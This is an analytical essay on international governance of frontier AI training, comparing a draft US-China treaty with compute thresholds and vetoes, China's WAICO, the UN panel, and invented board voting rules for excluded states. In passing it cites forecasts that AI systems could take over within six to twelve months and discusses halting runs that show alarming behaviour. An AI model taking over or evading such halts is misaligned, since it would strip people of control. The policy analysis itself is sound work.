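| Size of the training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A report to the treaty's technical body and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban, unless the technical body grants an exemption |

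By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and would have needed no approval. GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the ban's threshold. The threshold is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for further training of existing models.

In the middle band, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site, wherever the training takes place, and either can refuse approval or demand changes. A Kenyan university would need approval from both inspectors, but Kenya would have no say over training in California or Beijing. American and Chinese companies would still need approval from the other country's inspector.

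The approval rule would apply even to small laboratories. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A research institute could own such a cluster without asking anyone, but could legally use it for a month-long training run only if two foreign governments agreed.

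The draft's two-member Executive Council can act only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The effect of a refusal depends on what happens by default when no decision is made.

| Decision | Result if one of the two powers refuses |
|---|---|
| Raise or lower a training limit permanently | The old limit stays |
| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The run does not start |
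| Exempt an activity from the limits | The exemption fails |
| Pause a run that is already under way | The run can continue |
| Carry out a challenge inspection | No inspection takes place |
| Appoint a Director-General | The post stays empty |
| Recall the Director-General | The Director-General stays |

Each power could therefore prevent the other from starting a run in the middle band, but might not be able to stop the run once it had begun. If the technical body found worrying behaviour in an American system and ordered a pause, the United States could use its veto to cancel the order. The articles on the Council and on training contain no exception for a member whose own activity is at issue.

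Challenge inspections have the same difficulty. Under the chemical weapons treaty, neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If a two-member council copied that rule, nobody could decide a dispute between the United States and China. If only the accused had to stand aside, its main rival would decide alone. Additional members would be useful even if they cared nothing about representation, because they could judge disputes that did not involve them.

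The draft relies on the two powers' own intelligence services to make up for some of this. Both powers would continue to gather information independently, and the technical body would share with them what it learned about declared training runs. Other parties would have no right to these reports and would see sensitive information only if the Council invited them to a debate.

The two-member council could also deadlock over appointing the Director-General, who serves for four years and can have a second term. The Global Fund lowers the number of votes required if its board cannot agree on a director, but this would not help a council of two, because a simple majority of two is still both members. A long vacancy would leave nobody in the post that holds the emergency power to tighten limits for 30 days.

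Only Council members would fund the regular budget. This would spare poor countries the cost, but also deny them the bargaining power over budgets that developing states have used at the IAEA.

Scher and colleagues write that the Council "emulates" the IAEA Board, but the resemblance is slight because no IAEA governor has a veto. The Council would be closer to a UN Security Council with only two permanent members and no elected ones.

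### Reasons for a small council

The draft's main justification is that the two countries already have most of the power over frontier AI. Most of its development happens there, so no agreement can work without them. Scher and colleagues also argue that the agreement is more responsive and flexible if it limits "the number of parties required to modify it".

Flexibility matters because a fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third every year. If that continued for two years, a run of about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP could produce a system as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The Council would have to lower the limit by a factor of nine to keep the same systems out of reach. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which should slow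 their progress, but a sudden discovery could still require a quick change to the limit.

Neither argument establishes that only two states should vote. The importance of the United States and China is a good reason to give each a veto, since either could wreck the agreement by leaving, but other states could vote too. For example, if a council of 15 needed nine votes to pass a proposal, including those of both powers, each power would have a veto, and any seven of the other 13 members could also block the proposal.

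The argument about flexibility is stronger, but it depends on the consensus rule. Under consensus, each new member adds a veto, so a council of ten could be much slower than a council of two. No new member could block a decision alone if the council voted by majority, and a larger body that can outvote a few objectors might act faster than two rivals that must agree on everything.

A large council can also act quickly, at least on paper. The 41-member chemical weapons council has only 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection. In the draft AI treaty, the Director-General can make emergency changes immediately, so the Council would have 30 days to consider whether to keep them.

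Secrecy may be a better reason for keeping the Council small. Anyone who wants to train in the middle band must show the technical body all the training code and data. Companies and governments would be more reluctant to do this if the representatives of 35 states could see the material. But a board can vote on a summary, as the IAEA's usually does. The drawback is that most members then have to trust the staff.

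Scher and colleagues expect that the Council, which would start with two members, might admit other states with significant power or with "specific leverage over AI development", and they deliberately leave its eventual membership to negotiation. They also acknowledge that the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, and states with large economies or armed forces, will join the treaty only if it suits their interests. Some of these states might demand a seat as a condition of joining.

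A Council that grew in this way would resemble an IAEA Board with designated seats and no elected ones. States would gain seats because they could obstruct the treaty, and those that were only subject to its rules would be left out. The consensus rule would also make existing members cautious about admitting anyone, since each new member could block any decision.

Taiwan shows that leverage might not be enough. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so the treaty could hardly work without its cooperation. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without becoming a party to the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States. China would presumably refuse to let Taiwan join the Council, and under the consensus rule a single refusal would keep it out.

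### What the other states could object to

In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a conference in Shanghai that AI could not be governed by a handful of countries or companies, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was speaking generally rather than about the draft treaty, but his objection applies to it too.

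The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, but the draft bans the largest training runs for the United States and China as well. In this respect, the draft is better for the excluded states. A government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone has good reason to accept the draft treaty even without a vote, because a working ban would protect its citizens as much as anyone else's.

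The same government has reason to worry about how the ban might end, because the United States and China could agree to raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP and no other party could stop them. They could also exempt a particular activity above the limit if the Director-General considered it safe. If they used these powers for their own laboratories, the treaty would permit frontier AI only for those two countries.

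Scher and colleagues suggest strict conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as years of success in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The two states with the most to gain from resuming development would still decide whether the world had met those conditions. As long as they distrusted each other, each would probably block changes that favoured its rival, which would also protect the other states. The other states would lose this protection if the two made a deal.

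The paper contains some support for a wider vote. In response to the objection that the surveillance it proposes of chips and researchers might help authoritarian governments, it lists "multilateral controls" among the possible safeguards. That passage is about abuse at home, but if oversight by several governments can restrain one government's use of these powers, it could presumably also restrain two governments that use them together.

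Excluded states would have the most bargaining power before they joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next competitor reached the same point. Both countries therefore need other states to take part, especially those with chips, engineers and money.

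Many countries have little of any of these, and the draft would penalize them for staying out. Parties would deny non-members AI chips and the equipment to make them. They could also impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt a dangerous project by other means. Members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A small state might join on these terms without getting a vote. A group of states that negotiated together might get one, as most of the states that revised the IAEA's draft statute did.

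### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has promoted a body with a much larger membership. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, and any state may apply to join.

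Those 37 members include 16 Asian countries (SESEC counts Russia as Asian), 13 African, five Latin American or Caribbean, and three European. The United States is not a member. Six of the eight governments that voted against the Angarsk fuel reserve at the IAEA in 2009 are members: Brazil, Cuba, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. These six may fear, as they did with nuclear fuel, that a few advanced countries will decide what AI everyone else may develop.

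A Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that the agreement lays down decision procedures, but neither its report nor SESEC's gives the voting rule. The rule could make a large difference to which members can block a decision. If each of the 37 members had a vote and decisions needed two-thirds, 25 votes would pass a proposal and any 13 members could block it. WAICO has 13 African members. If the Council worked by consensus, any single member, whether China or Dominica, could block a proposal.

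But even an individual veto would give a member little control over frontier AI, because WAICO appears to have no power over developers. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. CCTV reported that membership would not place "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development. That wording could still allow necessary limits, but the published functions do not include licensing, inspection or limits on training.

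Members could still gain from WAICO, whose first priority is to help countries build their own AI capacity through training, joint research and better access to technology. This is closer to the IAEA's technical cooperation than to its safeguards. A say over technical standards might also matter commercially, because a country that adopts a standard may come to depend on the companies whose products meet it.

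SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, asks whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or simply spread Chinese standards. Most members have limited technical capabilities, so Chinese experts could strongly influence the drafts regardless of the formal votes. The GEF's staff and donors have a comparable advantage over the countries that receive its grants. If the rules allow it, a majority of WAICO's members could reject a standard they disliked, but they would find it harder to write a better one.

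WAICO was still being set up in late 2026. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported. On 9 November a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first to ratify it and that 38 countries were now founding members, according to Yicai. He described the ratification as a commitment to setting up the organisation.

### The UN panel and Dialogue

The UN has the widest membership of any of these bodies. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

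The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, so no government has a seat on it. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them. Every UN member has one vote in the Assembly, so excluded states would have a large majority on appointments if they voted together. The experts assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks but cannot tell governments what to do about them.

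The panel could still reduce one disadvantage that excluded states have on other boards. Most elected members of the IAEA Board cannot check the staff's evidence against intelligence of their own. A public assessment of AI risks would give a small country some independent basis for its position. But the panel has no inspectors, so it would depend on published research and on whatever developers chose to disclose about their unreleased systems.

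The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups to discuss AI governance. All UN members can take part. A state can use the meeting to criticise another state's developers, but it cannot obtain a binding decision against them there.

None of the bodies created by December 2026 gives excluded states a binding vote over frontier development. These states have the most influence in the UN and perhaps in WAICO, but neither body can stop a training run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give that power only to the United States and China. The agency Belfield proposes could give other states an indirect vote if its board granted the certificates and chip suppliers respected the board's decisions.

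## Which frontier AI decisions excluded states could veto, delay or only comment on

A board seat would give an excluded state more power over some AI decisions than others. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty with 186 members lets six of them develop frontier AI and gives each of the six a board seat. The other 180 members, the excluded states, form 18 constituencies of ten, and each constituency shares one seat. Each of the 24 seats has one vote.

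### Four ways to count 24 votes

| Rule | Votes needed | Members who can defeat the proposal | Can the 18 excluded members win without the six? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of all members | 13 | Any 12 | Yes, with five votes to spare |
| Two-thirds of all members | 16 | Any 9 | Yes, with two to spare |
| Two-thirds of each group | 4 of 6 and 12 of 18 | 3 privileged or 7 excluded | No |
| Staff approval stands unless the board overturns it | 16 to overturn | Any 9 who don't vote to overturn | Yes, with two to spare |

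If every pattern of votes were equally likely, a proposal would pass 42 per cent of the time under a simple majority, 8 per cent under two-thirds of all members and 4 per cent under two-thirds of each group. The six would still probably insist on two-thirds of each group for important decisions, because under the other two rules the excluded members could outvote them on everything.

Overturning a staff approval takes 16 votes, the same number as an ordinary two-thirds decision, but the approval stands unless the board reaches that number. Suppose all six privileged members favour a training run. If the run needs a two-thirds vote, nine excluded members can stop it. If the staff have already approved it, stopping it takes 16 votes, and the six need only three allies to save the approval.

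If each of the 18 excluded members had an 80 per cent chance of opposing the run, independently of the others, a permit that required a two-thirds vote would fail more than 99 per cent of the time. The same board would overturn a staff approval only about 27 per cent of the time. Real votes are not independent, and a sponsor that needs only three of the 18 as allies to protect an approval can concentrate its aid on the three that need it most.

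Each rule requires a fixed number of yes votes, so a member that stays away helps keep the default in place. Small states may stay away often. When the UN General Assembly voted on its scientific panel on AI, more delegations were absent than abstained or voted no, according to Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*. Small island states and smaller African countries were overrepresented among the absentees. The article, by a former IAEA insider, suggests they stayed away out of quiet dissatisfaction, but some of these missions may have lacked staff.

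### Permission for a larger training run

If the treaty caps the computing power anyone may use for a training run and a privileged state asks to exceed the cap, the run does not start unless the board approves it. The strongest role excluded states could realistically get is a veto, which any seven of their 18 board members could use because approval requires two-thirds of each group.

Excluded states have a good claim to this veto. They have given up frontier AI, and a dangerous system could harm them as much as it could harm the state that built it. The veto would also leave the six no worse off than they already are under the treaty, because it would only keep the cap in place.

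*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about military uses of AI research. It proposes that the objections of the communities most exposed to harm should "block projects rather than merely inform them". These vetoes would be limited to dangers defined in advance and open to appeal, and both rules would also make sense for vetoes over training runs. The paper is less convincing when it treats the IAEA as a model of veto power, because no governor on the IAEA's board has a veto.

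Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors might capture a veto. On the invented board, the veto's holders might also trade it for favours. An applicant needs 12 votes from the excluded states' members, so the last few to agree could ask for chips, aid or support in an unrelated dispute. It would be hard to show that their safety objections were insincere. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks contested judgements about blocking AI systems are unavoidable at present because the science of assessing their risks is so immature.

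Selling this veto would do limited harm, however. The run would go ahead, as it would have without a veto, and some excluded states would gain something in return. The main drawback is that a useful system might arrive late, or never if those states demanded too much.

States outside the treaty are a more serious problem. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei heads Anthropic, an American AI company, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but many governments would share his concern. If a non-member passed the cap, seven constituencies could hold the six back while the outsider continued. The treaty could suspend the veto once inspectors confirmed that the outsider had passed the cap, although they might find out too late.

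It also matters whether the applicant can vote. The 1982 text of the Law of the Sea Convention excluded the applicant's own state from the seabed council's decision on whether to reject a mining plan. If the AI board did the same, four of the other five privileged members would have to approve a run, so any two rivals could block it. That might prevent almost every application, so the applicant should probably keep its vote.

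If the six refused to accept a veto, excluded states could still ask for a power of delay. In the seabed authority's plenary, a fifth of the members can postpone the first vote on an important question by up to five days, but only once. A quarter of them can delay a vote until judges have advised whether the proposal is lawful. On a board of 24, a fifth would mean five members and a quarter would mean six.

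A veto over ordinary runs below the cap would be much harder to defend, because it could halt routine work. The staff could approve those runs, and their decision would stand unless 16 members voted to overturn it. The seabed council treats recommended mining plans in a similar way.

### A cap that falls by itself

Raising the cap for everyone is a larger step than permitting one run above it, so the same seven excluded members should be able to block an increase. Lowering the cap needs a different rule. If two-thirds of all members could lower it, the excluded states could lower it to zero without any privileged member's vote. If lowering it required two-thirds of each group, three privileged members could keep the cap in place while better algorithms made it less effective.

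The parties to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, faced a similar choice. They can tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. Originally, the states voting yes also had to account for at least half of the chemicals' total consumption, which gave the largest users a strong position. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced this requirement with separate majorities of the developing countries that qualified for special treatment and of the other parties. On the invented board, that would mean 16 votes in all, including at least four of the six and ten of the 18.

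The London Amendment also scheduled future cuts that would take effect without further action by the parties. Most industrialised parties had to reduce their use of carbon tetrachloride, a solvent, to 15 per cent of its 1989 level from 1995 and to zero from 2000.

An AI treaty could do the same by dividing its cap by three every year, to match the estimate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues use. The six would then need 12 excluded members' votes to stop the cap from falling, and seven excluded members could block them. If the board did nothing, the excluded states' protection would hold instead of slowly weakening.

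The schedule could easily be wrong, though. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall below 10²² in a little over four years. The treaty would then forbid a week's work on 16 chips, affecting hospitals and universities in excluded states, among others. The schedule would therefore need a minimum below which the cap could not fall without a vote.

The board would also need a faster way to make unscheduled changes. Montreal Protocol parties must receive proposals at least six months before the meeting that votes on them. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, the computing power needed for a given capability falls by about 42 per cent in those six months.

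### Emergency halts

A veto over halts would be much more dangerous than one over permits. Suppose a training run shows alarming behaviour and will continue unless the board stops it. If a halt required two-thirds of each group, the developer's government would need to persuade only seven excluded members not to vote for it. Those seven could trade their votes for aid or chips, and the dangerous run would continue while they bargained. If members sold a veto over permits, the outcome would be the same as if they had never had one, but a veto over halts could prevent the board from stopping a run it would otherwise have stopped.

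So excluded states would do better to trade any veto over halts for the power to order one. On the invented board, any nine members could have the power to halt a run for 30 days. Under the blocking formula, 16 members would then be needed to prevent a halt. The head of the staff could also have the power to order a 30-day halt, as in the draft treaty's provision for emergency changes to the limits.

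States outside the race may be well suited to this role. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, argues that society may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. An excluded state has no training run of its own to protect, but it may depend on a privileged state for AI services and will usually know less about the run.

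Nine constituencies could also demand money from a company's government by threatening to stop the company's most important run every month. The treaty could discourage this by allowing only one halt on the same evidence and by letting the board penalise frivolous requests. A long halt should also need wider support, perhaps two-thirds of each group. Three privileged members could then end a halt after 30 days, which would be a serious weakness if the danger was real.

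The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention contains a similar compromise. Three-quarters of the seabed council could order a company to suspend its operations to prevent serious harm to the sea, but the order expired after 30 days unless the council confirmed it by consensus. Under the same rule on a board of 24, a halt would need 18 votes, so the excluded members could order one alone if they all agreed, but any one privileged member could end it after 30 days by blocking consensus.

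Even so, a low threshold seems right for a short halt, because a false alarm would leave some expensive chips idle for a month, while missing a real danger might cause harm that can't be undone.

### What a delay is worth

A delay in 2026 gives some idea of how much time such powers could gain. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who published the estimate, thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the delay in capabilities.

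The estimate is for one company, which continued its other research while its competitors carried on. A board that delayed a single applicant for six weeks would probably gain about as little time, but one that stopped all frontier research everywhere for six weeks should gain close to six weeks.

Amodei nevertheless called the delay "very substantial", arguing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both judgements can be right, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead while hardly slowing the field.

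Excluded states that could delay a single training run would have good reason to sell that power instead of using it, because a delay could be very costly to the developer and add little to anyone's safety.

A delay on every new model gains more time. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model.

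Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

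Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period. On the invented board, seven members from excluded states might be able to extend it from 60 days to 90 for any model. They could use the extra month to have their own experts check the developer's safety tests, which might be more useful than the delay.

No rule of this kind would satisfy people, such as Lifland, who think the world needs many years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Only a cap that held for years could achieve that delay, so excluded states that wanted it would need a veto over raising the cap.

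Fast progress would also make slow procedures dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. If Christiano is right, a takeover might happen before a board that needed six months to hold a vote could finish it.

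### Inspections and secrets

Excluded states are best served if the inspection of a privileged member goes ahead by default, as under the chemical weapons treaty. Suppose any state can request an inspection, and stopping it takes 16 votes. If neither the accused nor the accuser's constituency can vote, the other five privileged members would need 11 of the remaining 17 excluded votes to stop it, so seven excluded members could protect the inspection by abstaining.

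Inspections would put the six's secrets at risk. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model. Scher and colleagues would let staff see code and data only under supervision, log what they looked at, and forbid inspectors to take away data or storage devices. With similar protections, a privileged state might accept an inspection requested by an excluded state if the staff carried it out.

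But secrecy can reduce a vote to little more than a comment. If the staff call a training run safe in a two-page summary, a board member without its own experts cannot check their judgment. The former insider writing in Envoy recalls that many officials from developing countries held senior posts at the IAEA while their own countries had limited scientific capacity, and describes the result as "participation without equal opportunity to learn, innovate, and lead".

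The default rule determines which side a lack of information hurts. If a run needs yes votes, an applicant that reveals too little may fail to get them. If a staff approval stands unless 16 members overturn it, opponents must argue against a run they can't examine. An excluded state that expects to know little should therefore prefer to vote on permits.

The board could reduce the problem by letting the excluded members appoint a few technical reviewers with full access to the files. The reviewers would keep the details secret but could tell all 18 members whether the summary was accurate. Privileged states would still worry about leaks. Excluded states would have to trust the reviewers, but they would have chosen those reviewers themselves.

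### A seventh frontier state

A state that had become capable of frontier development might ask to join the six. If the board did nothing, the state would remain excluded. If admission required the votes of two-thirds of each group, seven excluded members could veto it.

The excluded members would have reasons to use this power, because every new privileged seat weakens their position. With seven privileged members, the board would have 25 seats and a two-thirds majority would be 17 votes. The 18 excluded members could then lose only one vote and still overturn a staff approval. With eight privileged members they could lose none, and with ten they would need a privileged member's vote. Another developer might also make the race harder to control.

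On the other hand, a veto could help the original six keep their privilege. The AI Futures Project's plan would spread power across more companies and countries, which could make it harder for one government to dominate the others. Excluded states that hoped to qualify later would also want a fair test. The treaty should set out that test in advance, to avoid criteria as vague as the IAEA's. Candidates that passed could still need a vote, but members that refused them would have to give reasons.

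China's designated seat at the IAEA is only a loose precedent, because China already had nuclear weapons when it took the seat, whereas a seat on the AI board would come with permission to develop the technology.

### Money and access

Excluded states could have a veto over spending under the treaty, because governments have already accepted one at the GEF and the Global Fund. Excluded states would have less control over the size of the budget, since donors can withdraw.

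The inspection budget needs a separate rule. Excluded states could bargain over it, as developing states do at the IAEA, but if the six were also subject to inspection, blocking the budget would weaken a check on them. Three privileged members could also block it to escape inspection. It would be safer to continue the previous year's budget until the board agreed on a new one, though excluded states would lose a bargaining tool.

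Access to computing power would probably be the most valuable benefit. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips and other unmonitored channels. American authorities broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted chips in about seven months. A shared computing centre might therefore help enforcement as well as development.

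Excluded states would still need protection if the promised access never came. Under the London Amendment, a developing country that cannot meet its obligations because it lacks adequate money or technology can notify the treaty's staff. The other parties must consider the case at their next meeting, and until then no one can start non-compliance proceedings against it.

Copying this rule directly into an AI treaty would be risky, because a single forbidden training run might do far more than the limited damage a country did by using ozone-depleting chemicals for a few more years. The treaty could instead excuse the neglected state from its fees and some of its reporting duties, while keeping the ban on dangerous training. The state would have less leverage than if it had a right to stop complying, but the six would be more likely to accept this arrangement.

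### Choosing the head

If members can't agree on a new head, a deputy should take over with full powers, so that inspections and emergency halts remain possible. Excluded states could then delay an appointment without disabling the organisation.

To appoint a head, the board could start by requiring two-thirds of each group and lower the threshold after each failed vote, as the Global Fund does. It could not copy the Global Fund's last step, a simple majority of all members, because the excluded members could wait for that stage and then appoint anyone they liked with 13 of the 24 votes. If the 13 votes had to include at least two from privileged members, neither group could appoint a head alone.

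The seabed authority's council proposes candidates for Secretary-General, and its plenary elects one of them. Wolfrum (1995) identifies this division between the right to propose and the right to decide as a specific feature of the authority. Under the AI treaty, the board could propose a list of at least two candidates approved by two-thirds of each of its groups. The plenary, where 180 of the 186 members would be excluded states, would then choose between them. The excluded states would have the final choice, and the other six could keep anyone they distrusted off the list.

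### Amendments and expiring privileges

Excluded states need a veto over amendments, because otherwise the six could persuade enough others to remove the cap from the treaty. Requiring amendments to win two-thirds of each group in the plenary would give excluded states that veto. The same rule would also let the six block any amendment that reduced their privileges, so the division of seats might last as long as the treaty.

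The Law of the Sea Convention originally offered a way around this. If a review conference had not reached agreement after five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt changes to the mining system. These would bind every party, including those that had voted no, once three-quarters had ratified them. Industrialised countries had reason to object. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994) removed this procedure, and it prevails over the original mining provisions wherever the two conflict.

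An expiry date might work better. Once the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, the nuclear-weapon states no longer needed anyone's vote to keep their special position. An AI treaty could make the limits permanent but let the right of the six to apply for larger runs expire after ten years. Renewal would need two-thirds of each group, so seven of the 18 board members representing excluded states could block it. The six would therefore have to show by then that they had used the right responsibly.

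The six might not sign a treaty with such a clause. If they did, they might rush to train the largest permitted systems before the deadline. Renewing the right for five years at a time, well before it ran out, would reduce the pressure to rush but not remove it.

| Decision | If the board does nothing | Strongest workable role for excluded states | Main cost | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
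| Permit a run above the cap | The run does not start | Veto by 7 of 18 | Members may hold out for favours | IAEA approval of the Angarsk reserve |
| Change the cap | It falls on schedule to a minimum | Veto by 7 of 18 on raising it or stopping the fall | The schedule may be wrong | Montreal Protocol |
| Emergency halt | Training continues | Any 9 members can start a 30-day halt, but excluded states have no veto over halts | False alarms and threats | Seabed emergency orders of 1982 |
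| Inspect a privileged member | The inspection goes ahead | Any state can request one, and 7 others can protect it | Risk to secrets | Chemical weapons treaty |
| Admit a frontier state | It remains excluded | Veto by 7 of 18 | The original six keep their privilege longer | China's IAEA seat, loosely |
| Share benefits and set the budget | Inspections keep last year's budget and new benefits wait | Veto by 7 of 18 on spending, but not on what donors give | Recipients wait longest | GEF and Global Fund |
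| Appoint the head | A deputy takes over | Delay on the board and final choice in the plenary | A weak compromise candidate | Global Fund and seabed authority |
| Amend the treaty | The text stays, but the six's special right expires | Veto by more than a third of excluded states in the plenary, and by 7 of 18 board members on renewing the right | The six may refuse to join | Non-Proliferation Treaty, before 1995 |

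### Privileged states that refuse to join

A privileged state could reject the whole arrangement, as the United States has stayed out of the seabed treaty despite the concessions of 1994. It signed the revised agreement the day after its adoption, subject to ratification, and the President sent it to the Senate that October, according to the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994), but the United States has not ratified it.

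An American absence would matter much more in AI. Gomes cites data showing that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15 per cent. If either country stayed out, the board's votes would not restrain one of the main developers. Similarly, opposition to the Iraq draft in 2003 did not stop the United States, which could act without permission.

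So excluded states have reason to be selective about the vetoes they demand. A veto over every training run might keep the United States and China from joining. A veto over exceptional runs and a higher cap would burden them less, especially if three privileged members had the same power. The treaty would also give the six regular inspection of one another, which they could not easily get alone.

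How much the United States and China want to join such a board depends on whether they think they need to slow AI development together. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. An American government that accepted this argument would have a strong reason to join, and might tolerate votes for excluded states in order to get an agreement. If it expected to stay ahead and thought the risks were manageable, it would have little reason to let any other state hold a veto.

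A privileged state could also leave later, perhaps after the board had refused it permission for an important training run. A long notice period would help only if inspections and the cap applied throughout it. The departing state would lose the right to have its rivals inspected, and the remaining members could deny it chips or chipmaking equipment. That would be a serious threat to most countries, but a weaker one to a state that designed the best chips and had stockpiled them before leaving.
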